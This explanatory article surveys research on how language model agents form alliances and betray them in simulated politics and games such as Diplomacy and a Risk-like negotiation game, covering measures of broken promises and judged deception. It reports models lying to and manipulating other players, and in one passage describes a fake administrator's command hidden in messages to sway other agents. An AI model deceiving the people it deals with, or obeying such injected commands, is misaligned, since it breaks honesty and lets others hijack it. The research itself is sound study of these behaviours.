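# Coalitions and alliances among language model agents in simulated politics

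## What is a coalition of language model agents, and how is one simulated?

In simulated politics experiments, researchers give several language models the roles of states, parties, legislators or players in a negotiation game, let them talk and act, and record who sides with whom. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. On its own, it answers once and stops. A language model agent is a model running in a loop, where it receives a description of a situation, sends messages or chooses an action, and then receives an updated description. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the game or institution into text for the model and turns the model's replies into legal moves.

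Researchers study these coalitions partly for practical reasons. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imagine a G20 summit where nations send AI agents to bargain alongside human diplomats. Each agent would have to cooperate with others whose aims conflict with its own, and O'Neill and colleagues built a game to observe agents doing this.

### One turn of a simulation

The game is a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players hold troops on twelve territories. Each has a secret objective, to control two regions at opposite corners of the map, and the first to achieve it wins alone. Players can talk in private, send each other troops and agree on whom to attack.

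O'Neill and colleagues print a sample of the text the model reads when it plays "Commander Yellow". The text starts with the rules, then lists the surviving players and which territories border each other. Next, it describes the board as Yellow can see it. For example, NW Furnace belongs to Yellow and holds one army, while SE Keep is out of sight, so its owner is listed as "Unknown". The text ends with what Yellow has left for the turn (one conversation and two armies to send to another player) and its objective, the Southwest and the Northeast.

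The harness then lists the available actions and asks the model to choose one by returning a short record in a fixed format, with the action's name and details. If the model picks a private conversation, it has to name the other player, write a negotiation plan of one to three sentences and give a reason. The other player sees neither the plan nor the reason. The game pauses while the two exchange up to eight messages, and either can end the conversation early. The harness then asks Yellow for its next action, and repeats this until the turn ends.

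The model keeps nothing between these calls, so the harness provides memory by including a text record of earlier turns in each new prompt. In the sample, Green opened a conversation about Red's hold on a territory called NE Spire, and Yellow agreed with Green. Green then placed two armies on Yellow's territory SW Pass, and Yellow added three of its own. Yellow's prompt also includes the reasons it gave for its own moves at the time, in this case that SW Pass should be ready for the attack on SW Hollow that it and Green had agreed on.

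The wording of the harness is part of the experiment. In these prompts, the action that opens a private conversation is called "collude", and its description includes instructions to form alliances and propose deals. The mere presence of alliances in such a game is therefore weak evidence of anything. Which alliances form and when they break are more informative.

More complicated games need a more elaborate harness. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) adapted Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest, for language models. Their harness lists every legal move, keeps a private diary for each agent and records its relation to every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or sends something unusable, the harness tries again. If that fails, the unit stays where it is or the player sends no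 message. Even so, the game engine rejected roughly 6 to 14 percent of the orders. These errors can distort counts of betrayals, because a garbled order to support an ally can look the same on the board as a decision to abandon it.

### Coalitions, alliances and blocs

A coalition is a set of agents that act together to get something none of them could get alone, such as a majority in a parliament. An alliance is an agreement between agents to help or spare each other. Yellow and Green form an alliance when they agree on the attack on SW Hollow, even if the alliance never benefits them. A bloc is a set of agents that repeatedly act or vote alike, with or without an agreement. Ten copies of the same model with the same instructions would probably vote as a bloc without communicating.

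A voting record is enough to identify a bloc, but identifying an alliance also requires reading the agents' messages. The messages are also needed to identify a betrayal, which is an action against an ally that breaks a commitment the agent made to that ally. Attacking a neighbour is not a betrayal if the attacker had promised that neighbour nothing.

### Promises that nothing enforces

An agreement is binding if the rules enforce it, for instance if the game software blocks an attack on a treaty partner or takes troops from a player who breaks a deal. O'Neill and colleagues mention such penalties as something to try later. In their game, as in most of the war games, agreements are non-binding. A player may lie or change its mind, and the only consequence is how the other players react.

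The messages in such a game are cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why such messages can still carry information. Its first example is a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, while the firm does not. The firm has a demanding job and an easy one. If the applicant would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says about her ability.

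Farrell and Rabin use two tests for promises about future conduct. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests if the speaker wants company at dinner. A promise to work hard in a prisoner's dilemma fails both. In their version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack, but if only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep the promise, and each would like to be believed even when the promise is false.

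Some cases fall in between, such as a hunt in which two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter has reason to keep the promise "I will hunt stag" once the other believes it, since 9 beats 8. But a hunter who has already decided on rabbits would make the same promise, since 8 beats 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the promise is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but still suspect that talking would do a good deal to help both hunters choose stag.

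Alliances in the war games fall all along this range. Yellow's promise to attack SW Hollow is fairly safe because Yellow needs the Southwest anyway, though Green cannot see Yellow's objective and has to guess. A promise to leave Green's undefended border alone looks much more like the prisoner's dilemma. It holds, if at all, because Green can retaliate or withhold troops later, and that threat weakens as the game nears its end.

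### Groups that never settle

When promises play no part and every agent has well-defined preferences, the agents often sort themselves into groups and stay there, but in some simple cases they cannot.

The hedonic game is the tool for showing this. Each agent ranks all the groups it could belong to, including a group of one. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) defines each agent as caring only about who is in its own group, not how the others are grouped. This is a real simplification, since a player in a war game cares a great deal whether its two neighbours have allied. An outcome is a partition, a division of all the agents into non-overlapping groups. The partition is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather move to another of the groups or be alone.

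Aziz and Savani use a standard example with three agents. A likes B best, B likes C best, and C likes A best. Each prefers any pair to being alone, and being alone to a group of three. With ≻ for "is better than", the rankings are:

- A: {A, B} ≻ {A, C} ≻ {A} ≻ {A, B, C}
- B: {B, C} ≻ {A, B} ≻ {B} ≻ {A, B, C}
- C: {A, C} ≻ {B, C} ≻ {C} ≻ {A, B, C}

Three agents can form only five partitions, so one can check them all.

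- **All three together.** Each would rather be alone, so any of them leaves.
- **All three alone.** Each would rather be in a pair, so A, for example, joins B.
- **A and B together, C alone.** A has its favourite partner. B does not, and moves to C.
- **B and C together, A alone.** B is now content, but C prefers A and moves to A.
- **A and C together, B alone.** C is content, but A prefers B and moves to B, which restores the pair of A and B.

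No partition is stable, and the agents can cycle through the last three forever. Nash stability lets an agent move without the consent of the group it joins, but the result would be the same if consent were required, because an agent on its own always prefers company and would welcome the newcomer. Each move in the loop leaves behind an agent that was with its favourite partner. Someone who watched only the moves would see repeated desertions, even though every agent has fixed preferences, follows them correctly and has deceived nobody.

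The same problem can arise with only two agents if one gains from working together and the other loses. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give an example with a strong agent and a weak one in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, which tests whether language model agents reach stable partitions. Alone, the strong agent earns 0.85 and the weak one 0.25. Together they produce only 0.63, because the weak agent adds no new skill and coordination reduces their output. They split this equally, at about 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore always earns more by joining the strong one, which always earns more by leaving.

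Agents can also switch back and forth because their preferences are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly joined and left the same group for this reason. Its preferences scored only 0.62 for consistency, where 1 means it always gives the same answer to the same comparison. This behavior looks much like the loop of A, B and C. To distinguish the two, one has to give the agent the same choice several times or know the payoffs.

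When agent B leaves agent A for agent C, the move is a betrayal if B had promised to stay and otherwise just a change of partner. It may be a sensible choice in either case, so the move alone is little evidence of B's honesty or competence.

### Kinds of simulation

Experiments differ in how much they leave to the agents. In a conquest game, the agents pick their own allies. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) instead simulates the talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election among the three parties that actually governed. It uses one model for each party and a formateur, the party or person charged with drafting the coalition agreement. *PoliticalSim* (2026) covers elections and legislatures, and lets researchers switch single mechanisms on and off while the rest stays the same.

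| Kind of simulation | What is at stake | Who assigns the sides | Do promises bind? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest games (Duffy and colleagues; O'Neill and colleagues) | Territory and survival | The agents | No | Winning, or a score for survival and territory |
| Social deduction games, such as Werewolf | Victory for one's team | The rules | No | The team wins |
| Partition games (Guo and colleagues) | A share of what the group produces | The agents, by moving between groups | No, an agent may leave in any round | A Nash-stable partition; correct answers from the groups |
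| Party coalition talks (Van Mulders and colleagues) | The government's programme on 22 topics | The researchers | The simulation ends with the agreed text, so nobody gets to break it | An agreement that resembles the real one |
| Legislatures (*PoliticalSim*) | Votes on legislation | The researchers | Party discipline is a setting | Behaviour that fits political science theory |

When researchers assign agents to sides in advance, loyalty mostly shows that a model can keep to a role, not that it would choose to stay with an ally it could have left.

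### Incentives or training

There are two broad explanations for why an agent makes such a decision. It may work out what its position calls for by considering who threatens it, who can help, and how a broken promise would hurt it. Or it may be following a training prior, which is a tendency learned in training that it would show whatever the game's incentives.

Models likely bring priors from their training into a simulation. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers. Van Mulders and colleagues argue that this makes models too neutral and agreeable to play a committed partisan, so they trained their party agents further. O'Neill and colleagues see a similar tension between the roles of helpful assistant and competitive player. They also gave their territories invented names, partly to limit the influence of what a model has learned about real places, but this does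 not remove habits of politeness.

What a model's training data contain about Diplomacy may affect how it plays. Duffy and colleagues describe the game as too open-ended for a model to solve from memory, which is plausible for whole games. But they also suggest that models may order their units to stand still so often because the training data contain little on Diplomacy strategy. If a lack of text on strategy can affect play, the text that is in the data can too.

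Both explanations can apply to one decision. An agent may calculate correctly which neighbour is weakest and then, out of habit, accept the first deal that neighbour offers. The two explanations may also predict the same behaviour. When Green complains about Red's position in the Northeast, Yellow replies that it agrees "completely". An agreeable model would write that to anyone, but a calculating player would write it too, because Yellow needs the Northeast for itself. The transcript alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct. A counterfactual test, which reruns the simulation with one thing changed, might show this. A researcher could change Yellow's objective to the Northwest and the Southeast, keep everything else the same, and see whether Yellow still agrees completely.

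## How do language models ally and betray in the game of Diplomacy?

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who each run one of the great powers of Europe in 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The game has no dice, and a player who wants to gain territory usually needs help from a neighbour who often wants the same territory. Researchers therefore use the game to test whether a language model keeps its promises when it would gain by breaking them.

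### Why players need allies and leave them

The board has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre lets its owner keep one unit, an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four units and everyone else with three. The first player to hold 18 centres wins alone, and if nobody does, the survivors can share a draw.

Each turn starts with negotiation, much of it private. All players then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a rules page for public games between models in 2025, lists four kinds of order. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit that is holding in or moving to a neighbouring province. A fleet can also carry an army across the sea.

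In a fight, each unit has a strength of 1 and each valid support adds 1. The stronger side wins, and an attacker that only ties stays where it is. Suppose Italy has an army in Venice and wants Trieste, where Austria has a fleet. Germany has an army in Tyrolia, which borders both provinces.

- If Italy attacks alone, it is 1 against 1, and the attack fails.
- If the German army supports the attack, it is 2 against 1. Italy takes Trieste and the fleet has to retreat.
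- If the German army supports the attack but an Austrian army in Vienna supports the fleet, it is 2 against 2, and the attack fails.
- Germany may also promise Italy support and secretly make a deal with Austria. The German army moves on Venice with the Austrian fleet's support. Italy's attack on Trieste fails at 1 against 1, so its army is still in Venice, where it loses 2 against 1.

The German army in Tyrolia could help Italy or take Venice from it, and Italy only finds out which when everyone reveals their orders. No rule punishes Germany for lying. If Germany takes Venice and keeps it, Germany can build a unit and Italy has to remove one, which leaves Italy less able to retaliate. But Germany may need Italy's help again two turns later, and the other players will have seen it break its promise. Still, a player who wants to win outright eventually has to turn on its allies, or at least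 get ahead of them.

### Cicero

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Diplomacy was long thought to be beyond AI because it takes social coordination as well as tactics. In 2022, Meta presented two Diplomacy agents. Diplodocus played a variant without messages, in which players must guess each other's intentions from their moves, and Cicero played the full game.

Cicero combined a fairly small language model, trained on human games, with a separate planning module, rather than running a general-purpose model in a loop. The planning module chose a set of moves, and the language model then wrote messages to fit them. This arrangement should make most messages true at the time of writing, though the plan can still change before the orders are due.

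In an online league against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and placed in the top 10 percent of those who played several games. Meta said it wanted Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" and never to backstab an ally on purpose. Cross (2026) quotes these aims in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* but says Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep.

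*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful check of how Cicero behaved. It first tests whether Cicero's messages helped it. In 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three of the seven could send messages. In some games these three wrote freely, in others only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Compared with random messages, the best form of communication gained Cicero 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of one agent may have little to tell each other because they already plan alike, so this is weaker evidence about talk between Cicero and people.

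Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that bots were playing, played with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. This somewhat overstates its edge, because it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. But it also finished with more supply centres on average than people who played the same power. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, while as Italy the averages were only 4.1 and 3.9.

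A program counted broken commitments by extracting the moves that players committed to in their messages and comparing them with the players' final orders. A commitment counts as broken if the player didn't order the move, whatever the reason. By this count, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to each other.

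So Cicero may have been more reliable than its opponents, but the evidence is weak. The rates are based on 53, 63 and 35 flagged messages, and in a check of the program that flagged them, only about half of the flagged messages involved a real broken commitment. The program also missed nearly a third of the real ones, and it can detect only broken commitments about specific moves. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero, which was playing Turkey, by agreeing to work with it against Austria. The program could not detect this because the agreement did not mention a particular move.

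People also labelled their own messages as true or false, which captures intention much better. They marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to other people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 percent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3 and 2.0 percent, so people lied to Cicero more often, but by a smaller factor than in the published rates. Cicero's own messages have no such labels. People suspected 14.4 percent of them of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, so Cicero's reputation was worse than its measured record.

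Cicero was also less persuasive than human players. Players entered their planned moves before each round of talks, and Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a success when someone adopted a suggested move that was not in their plan. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for people's suggestions to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered the alliance building that top human players rely on. That seems right to the extent that Cicero's tactical lead is large and every measure of its communication is modest.

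Two later systems were also trained specifically for Diplomacy. Richelieu improves by playing against itself, and DipLLM uses only a small amount of further training.

### A harness for general-purpose models

Duffy and colleagues built their harness so that models could play with no such training, and much of the work went into describing the board. For each unit, the text gives the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and supply centres, and the shortest paths to them. The printed sample describes an Italian army in Venice, next to an Austrian fleet in Trieste. It also lists Tyrolia as an unclaimed supply centre, though Tyrolia has no supply centre on the standard board. The error may be only in the printed sample, but a model that wasted a move on Tyrolia because of such a line would look like a poor strategist.

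In one benchmark, the model under test plays France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Each negotiation phase has three rounds of messages, and the games stop in 1925. The score is the sum of the years survived, the supply centres held and, for a winner, the years remaining before 1925. Years are counted from 1900, so a France that survives until 1925 and holds ten centres scores 35.

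In Duffy and colleagues' score table, OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, Kimi-K2 second with 40.6, and Gemma-3-12b, the smallest model, last with 29.4. Larger models mostly did better, though Llama-3.3-70B scored 38.1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 35.4. The top models' margins of error overlap. The score doesn't reflect how a player got its territory, so a loyal ally and one that repeatedly betrayed its allies would tie if they held the same number of centres in 1925.

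Full games are expensive to run and vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues also use a method they call Critical State Analysis. They freeze a game at an important moment and replay that one phase 30 to 120 times with something changed, which takes about one eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would. This kind of counterfactual test could separate the effects of incentives from those of habit, but they mostly used it to improve prompts and study persuasion.

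In the persuasion experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to change that using an assigned method. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if the recipient stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies succeeded in 11 percent of attempts, and a fake administrator's command hidden in the message succeeded in 31 percent. Lies and apologies both did markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which almost never succeeded. The experiment stopped before the powers issued orders, so it did not test whether the recipient would then have sent Turkey any support.

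Prompts strongly affected play. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 percent of the time. After Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three steps, the rate fell to 24.1 percent. The final version described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France with this version, won nine games out of ten instead of three.

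These prompts also affect alliances. The first rewrite told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' moves second. A model that follows this instruction will probably let down its allies more often, so a count of its betrayals would partly reflect the prompt. Duffy and colleagues also found that models tended to be influenced by orders from earlier turns, and that their orders succeeded more often when the prompt left out this history. An agent that supports the same ally for five turns might therefore be loyal, or it might be copying its earlier orders.

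### Which promises models break

Duffy and colleagues measured how reliably four models kept promises, using eight games for each. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and, when there were several, selected only the one it was most confident about. A second instance checked whether France's next orders fulfilled that promise. The table shows the share of promises of each type that France broke.

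| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (not to interfere) | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence (not to attack each other) | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Offence (to attack together) | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support (for another unit) | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises to leave someone alone. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand strategic trade-offs, because they are more likely to keep promises that don't tie up their units.

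Invalid orders may explain the pattern about as well. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires a valid support order, the type models struggled with most. Because failing to act also counts as breaking a promise, an unknown share of that 66 to 76 percent comes from mistakes in writing orders.

The difference between Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash is harder to explain by botched orders. The two models broke promises of support and joint attack at similar rates, but Kimi-K2 broke promises of neutrality and non-aggression nearly three times as often, and a botched order rarely results in an attack on a neighbour. Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks more often than the other models, but that explains little of the gap. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each kind at its own usual rate, it would still have broken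 about 48 percent of them.

The count has other weaknesses. The reliability check compared GPT-4o with itself at three settings, on 50 messages. Raw agreement was 84 percent, or a moderate 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The judge is therefore fairly consistent, but the check didn't test whether a human player would agree with it. The judge also compares promises only with the next set of orders, so France would score as a highly reliable ally if it kept its word for six turns to set up one devastating attack. And the count doesn't distinguish a lie from a change of mind, because it doesn't measure what France intended when it made the promise.

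### The public games of 2025

The best-known stories about models in Diplomacy come from games that Every, a technology newsletter, streamed in June 2025 with an earlier version of this project. Eighteen models took part, seven per game, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. DeepSeek's R1 told a rival, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight."

*AI Diplomacy*, the makers' post on Product Hunt, describes o3 as a master manipulator that won by lying and betraying other players, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* adds that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and led different players to believe different things about the game.

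People who watched the games picked these accounts as highlights. The accounts show that o3 could keep up a deception for a long time, but not how often it did so. The later count of broken promises doesn't show this either, because its four models did not include o3 or Claude 4 Opus.

The harness also records how each model rates its relations with the other powers, which gives a little more evidence on Claude 4 Opus. For all the other models, these ratings fell steeply as the model gained supply centres. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Duffy writes that most models became "drunk with power" while Claude softened as it grew stronger.

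But a player with 14 centres must take four more from the others to win, and they have good reason to unite against it, so rating them as enemies may be accurate. Large powers also tend to appear late in the game, and ratings move from neutral towards the extremes over time, which may explain part of the decline. Claude 4 Opus is more interesting because it was an exception under the same rules. Still, a rating only states how a model describes a relationship, and it would be useful to know whether Claude's orders were equally friendly.

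The same article reports on a set of 20 games in which models played France against weaker opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 was the strongest model on the ordinary prompt. GPT-5 went from "a patsy" to a formidable contender when its prompt told it to play aggressively, so testing it only on the ordinary prompt would have understated its ability.

### What happens when models cannot talk

If alliances help, players should do better when they can negotiate. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and social reasoning tests, had four agents play Diplomacy, first without negotiation and then with it.

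| Model | Supply centres, no talk | Supply centres, talk | Successful attacks, no talk | Successful attacks, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 44% | 83% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 69% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 14% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 23% | 20% |

Negotiation hurt the performance of OpenAI's o1 the most, and its predecessor o1-preview also did worse. The other four models did about the same or better. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts planning in models that otherwise reason well.

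For o1, the order data don't fit well with the idea that talking muddled its planning. More of its attacks should then have failed, but its success rate nearly doubled. It seems more likely that o1 made agreements that kept it from conquering territory. In a separate analysis of messages from six-agent games, it made about nine peaceful proposals for every hostile one, by far the highest ratio, and other players accepted two thirds of its proposals. Another possibility is that its rivals used the talks to ally against it. The results give only one figure per model, with no margin of error, so chance could also explain the smaller changes.

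Duffy and colleagues found something similar with o3. When players couldn't send messages, it beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' score, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). With messages, it led by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). The researchers suspect that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

That would be odd for o3, which manipulated other players so skillfully in the public games. It may play differently against weak opponents with a minimal prompt, or the highlights of those games may have made it look more ruthless than it was. It's also possible that being able to talk helped Kimi-K2 and didn't hurt o3. The two leads may not even differ reliably, since one result being clear and the other unclear doesn't establish a clear difference between them.

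The closest SPIN-Bench comes to counting betrayals is measuring how often a model's messages match its own negotiation strategy, as judged by another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All six models scored above 98 percent, but this doesn't show that they were honest, because a model that plans to deceive Turkey and then does so also matches its strategy. SPIN-Bench also reports that the models tended to stick to simple patterns of communication and, unlike skilled human players, rarely changed strategy in response to a betrayal.

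### How models negotiate compared with people

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, December 2025) labels messages for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

In human games, players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers with the same number of centres. These results don't show that the tactics cause success, since people who write longer messages use more of every tactic, and a player whose game is going well may have more to discuss.

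To compare models with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and had three fairly small models write a reply to the last message in each. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, was furthest from it and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three fell short of people on personal thoughts and reassurance. Further training on 18,420 messages from phases in which the human player gained centres brought the models closer to the human style, but much less so on those two tactics.

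Reassurance matters in Diplomacy because a player who plans to take an ally's province needs that ally to feel safe until the orders are in. But a sincere reassurance gets the same label as one that covers an attack. Li and colleagues did not count lies or broken promises, and their models never had to submit an order, so the results don't show whether the more human-sounding models would be better allies or more convincing traitors. Li and colleagues also did not test whether the training improved play.

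### Do models have a personality?

People who write about these games often describe o3 as a schemer and Claude as a pacifist. In a chart posted in September 2026, however, Claude models lie and betray the most, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wins without doing either. The chart is very weak evidence because, without its original source or method, we can't tell how many games it covers, what instructions the models had, or what counted as a lie.

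Still, if a careful study found the same reversal, it would be evidence against the idea that a company's models share a character, so that one could trust the next Claude because an earlier one was loyal. Each model might still have its own tendencies, which its developer can change between versions, on purpose or by accident. Even training on Diplomacy itself might change them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for changes in agents' behaviour during such training, and its candidates include cooperative alliance language and messages that mask aggressive intentions.

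The modest claim has its own problems, because the same model can behave very differently in different circumstances. GPT-5's behavior changed with its prompt. Kimi-K2 was aggressive towards weak opponents and restrained against strong ones. Sometimes the rules require deception. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had various models play Blood on the Clocktower, a bluffing game in which some players are on an evil team and have to deceive the others. A model that lies well in that role has shown skill, but we learn little about whether it would lie to an ally when it had a choice.

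Attributing a reversal to the models would require running the old and new ones in the same harness, with the same prompts, opponents and judge. The opponents need to match because a newer model playing against newer rivals has different incentives to betray. If the tendency is a stable trait, it should also appear in other games where allies have to part, such as So Long Sucker or Cooperate to Compete.

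To tell lies from mistakes, an audit would also need to know what an agent intended when it made a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues do this for simpler repeated games in *When Agents Lie*. Their agents deliberate in private, announce an action and then act, so researchers can check whether an agent that broke its announcement had planned to do so or changed its mind later. The same approach could work in Diplomacy with the agents' private diaries, although a diary may be an incomplete record of why a model acts.

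Honest victories by GPT-6 Astra would not necessarily mean that it has a more honest character than o3. Cicero also won most of its games while breaking few detectable commitments, apparently because it was so much better at tactics than its opponents. A player who can take Trieste without Germany's help has less reason to lie to Germany. Testing such a model's loyalty would require putting it in a position where it loses unless it betrays someone. Claude 4 Opus reportedly chose to lose in that position.

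## What do agents do in other games where allies must part?

In Diplomacy, survivors can share a draw, so a player who never leaves an ally can still avoid losing. Cooperate to Compete and So Long Sucker each have a single winner, so at least one member of every alliance must lose. Other games, such as Blood on the Clocktower, assign the sides at the start and test a different ability.

### Bargaining in Cooperate to Compete

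O'Neill and colleagues built Cooperate to Compete, a Risk-like game with secret objectives, in which a player can find out whether a neighbour needs the same region only by talking and watching. Each turn, a player has two armies it can send to others, and it loses them if it doesn't use them. The player loses nothing directly by giving them away, but they strengthen a rival, so they serve as a currency in the private talks.

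People played against models in 82 games. O'Neill and colleagues then ran the same 82 starting positions twice with models only. The first run used their reference agents, which represent the average model, and the second used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models tested. People were about as strong as the top three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast) and stronger than the other three.

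| Measure | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises per deal to give support armies | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises per deal to receive them | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Commitments per deal, both sides together | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Commitments kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
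| Opponents approached for talks, out of three | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

(One passage of the paper puts the human deal rate at 83.5 percent, which is still well below the models' rates.)

The models gave away far more than people did. People promised support in about one in 17 deals and received a promise of it in about one in three. Gemini 3.1 Pro promised support in roughly half of its deals and received a promise in about a quarter. It also accepted four fifths of its deals without asking for better terms. One would expect this from a model trained to be agreeable, though it could also result from a poor estimate of what support is worth.

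The evidence that people are less reliable is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues first wrote that people are significantly less reliable partners than the models, but while the gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant, the gap of about five points between people and the average model is not. In their conference abstract, O'Neill and colleagues make a narrower claim that compares only the best human players with the best model.

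Reliability is also a poor guide to honesty. GPT-5.2 read the negotiations, including the private reasons of the player who started each one, and judged whether a player had lied, misled the other or hidden an important intention in bad faith. It found deception in 31.2 percent of negotiations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that kept the most promises, compared with 20.2 percent for the average model. There is no comparable figure for people, because they don't write down a reason for each message as the models do.

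O'Neill and colleagues conclude that people shift alliances more fluidly than models do. They measure this partly with a score for how far a player separates the opponents it talks to from those it attacks. For each opponent, they count the player's attacks and the conversations the player started. They add up the smaller count for each opponent, divide by the sum of the larger counts, and subtract the result from 1. A player who starts four conversations with Green and attacks only Red, four times, scores 1 − 0/8 = 1. A player who starts two conversations with each and attacks each twice scores 1 − 4/4 = 0. The average model scored 0.93 and people 0.85, so people more often negotiated with someone they also fought.

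But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.84, and it approached nearly as many opponents as people did. Strong players, whether human or not, may therefore tend to form fluid alliances. In generosity, however, the strongest model differed from people even more than the average model did.

### Changing how an agent bargains

O'Neill and colleagues next tested whether the models could do better by bargaining differently. They changed one player's instructions and played 162 starting positions for each change. The table also shows how often GPT-5.2 judged that player to be deceptive and how often the player kept its commitments.

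| Change to one player | Games won | Win rate | Deceptive negotiations | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| May not negotiate | 20 | 12.3% | – | – |
| Stay with one partner | 27 | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Make ambitious demands | 50 | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for support armies | 50 | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 53 | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

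The p-values for the five comparisons run from 0.013 to 0.10, so no single row would pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which requires a value below 0.01. The overall pattern is more convincing, since both restrictions hurt and all three bargaining instructions helped.

The loyal player had to pick one partner at the start and return to it every turn. Even without this instruction, the agents were fairly faithful in whom they talked to, approaching only 1.5 of their three opponents on average. The instruction lowered that to 1.2. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a player must be free to form and break alliances to do well. The results only partly support this. A player that can't negotiate at all clearly does worse, but the loss from sticking with one partner could be chance (p = 0.10).

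The player lost almost nothing by asking for better terms much more often, since 95 percent of its negotiations still ended in a deal. This means its opponents had been willing to concede more all along.

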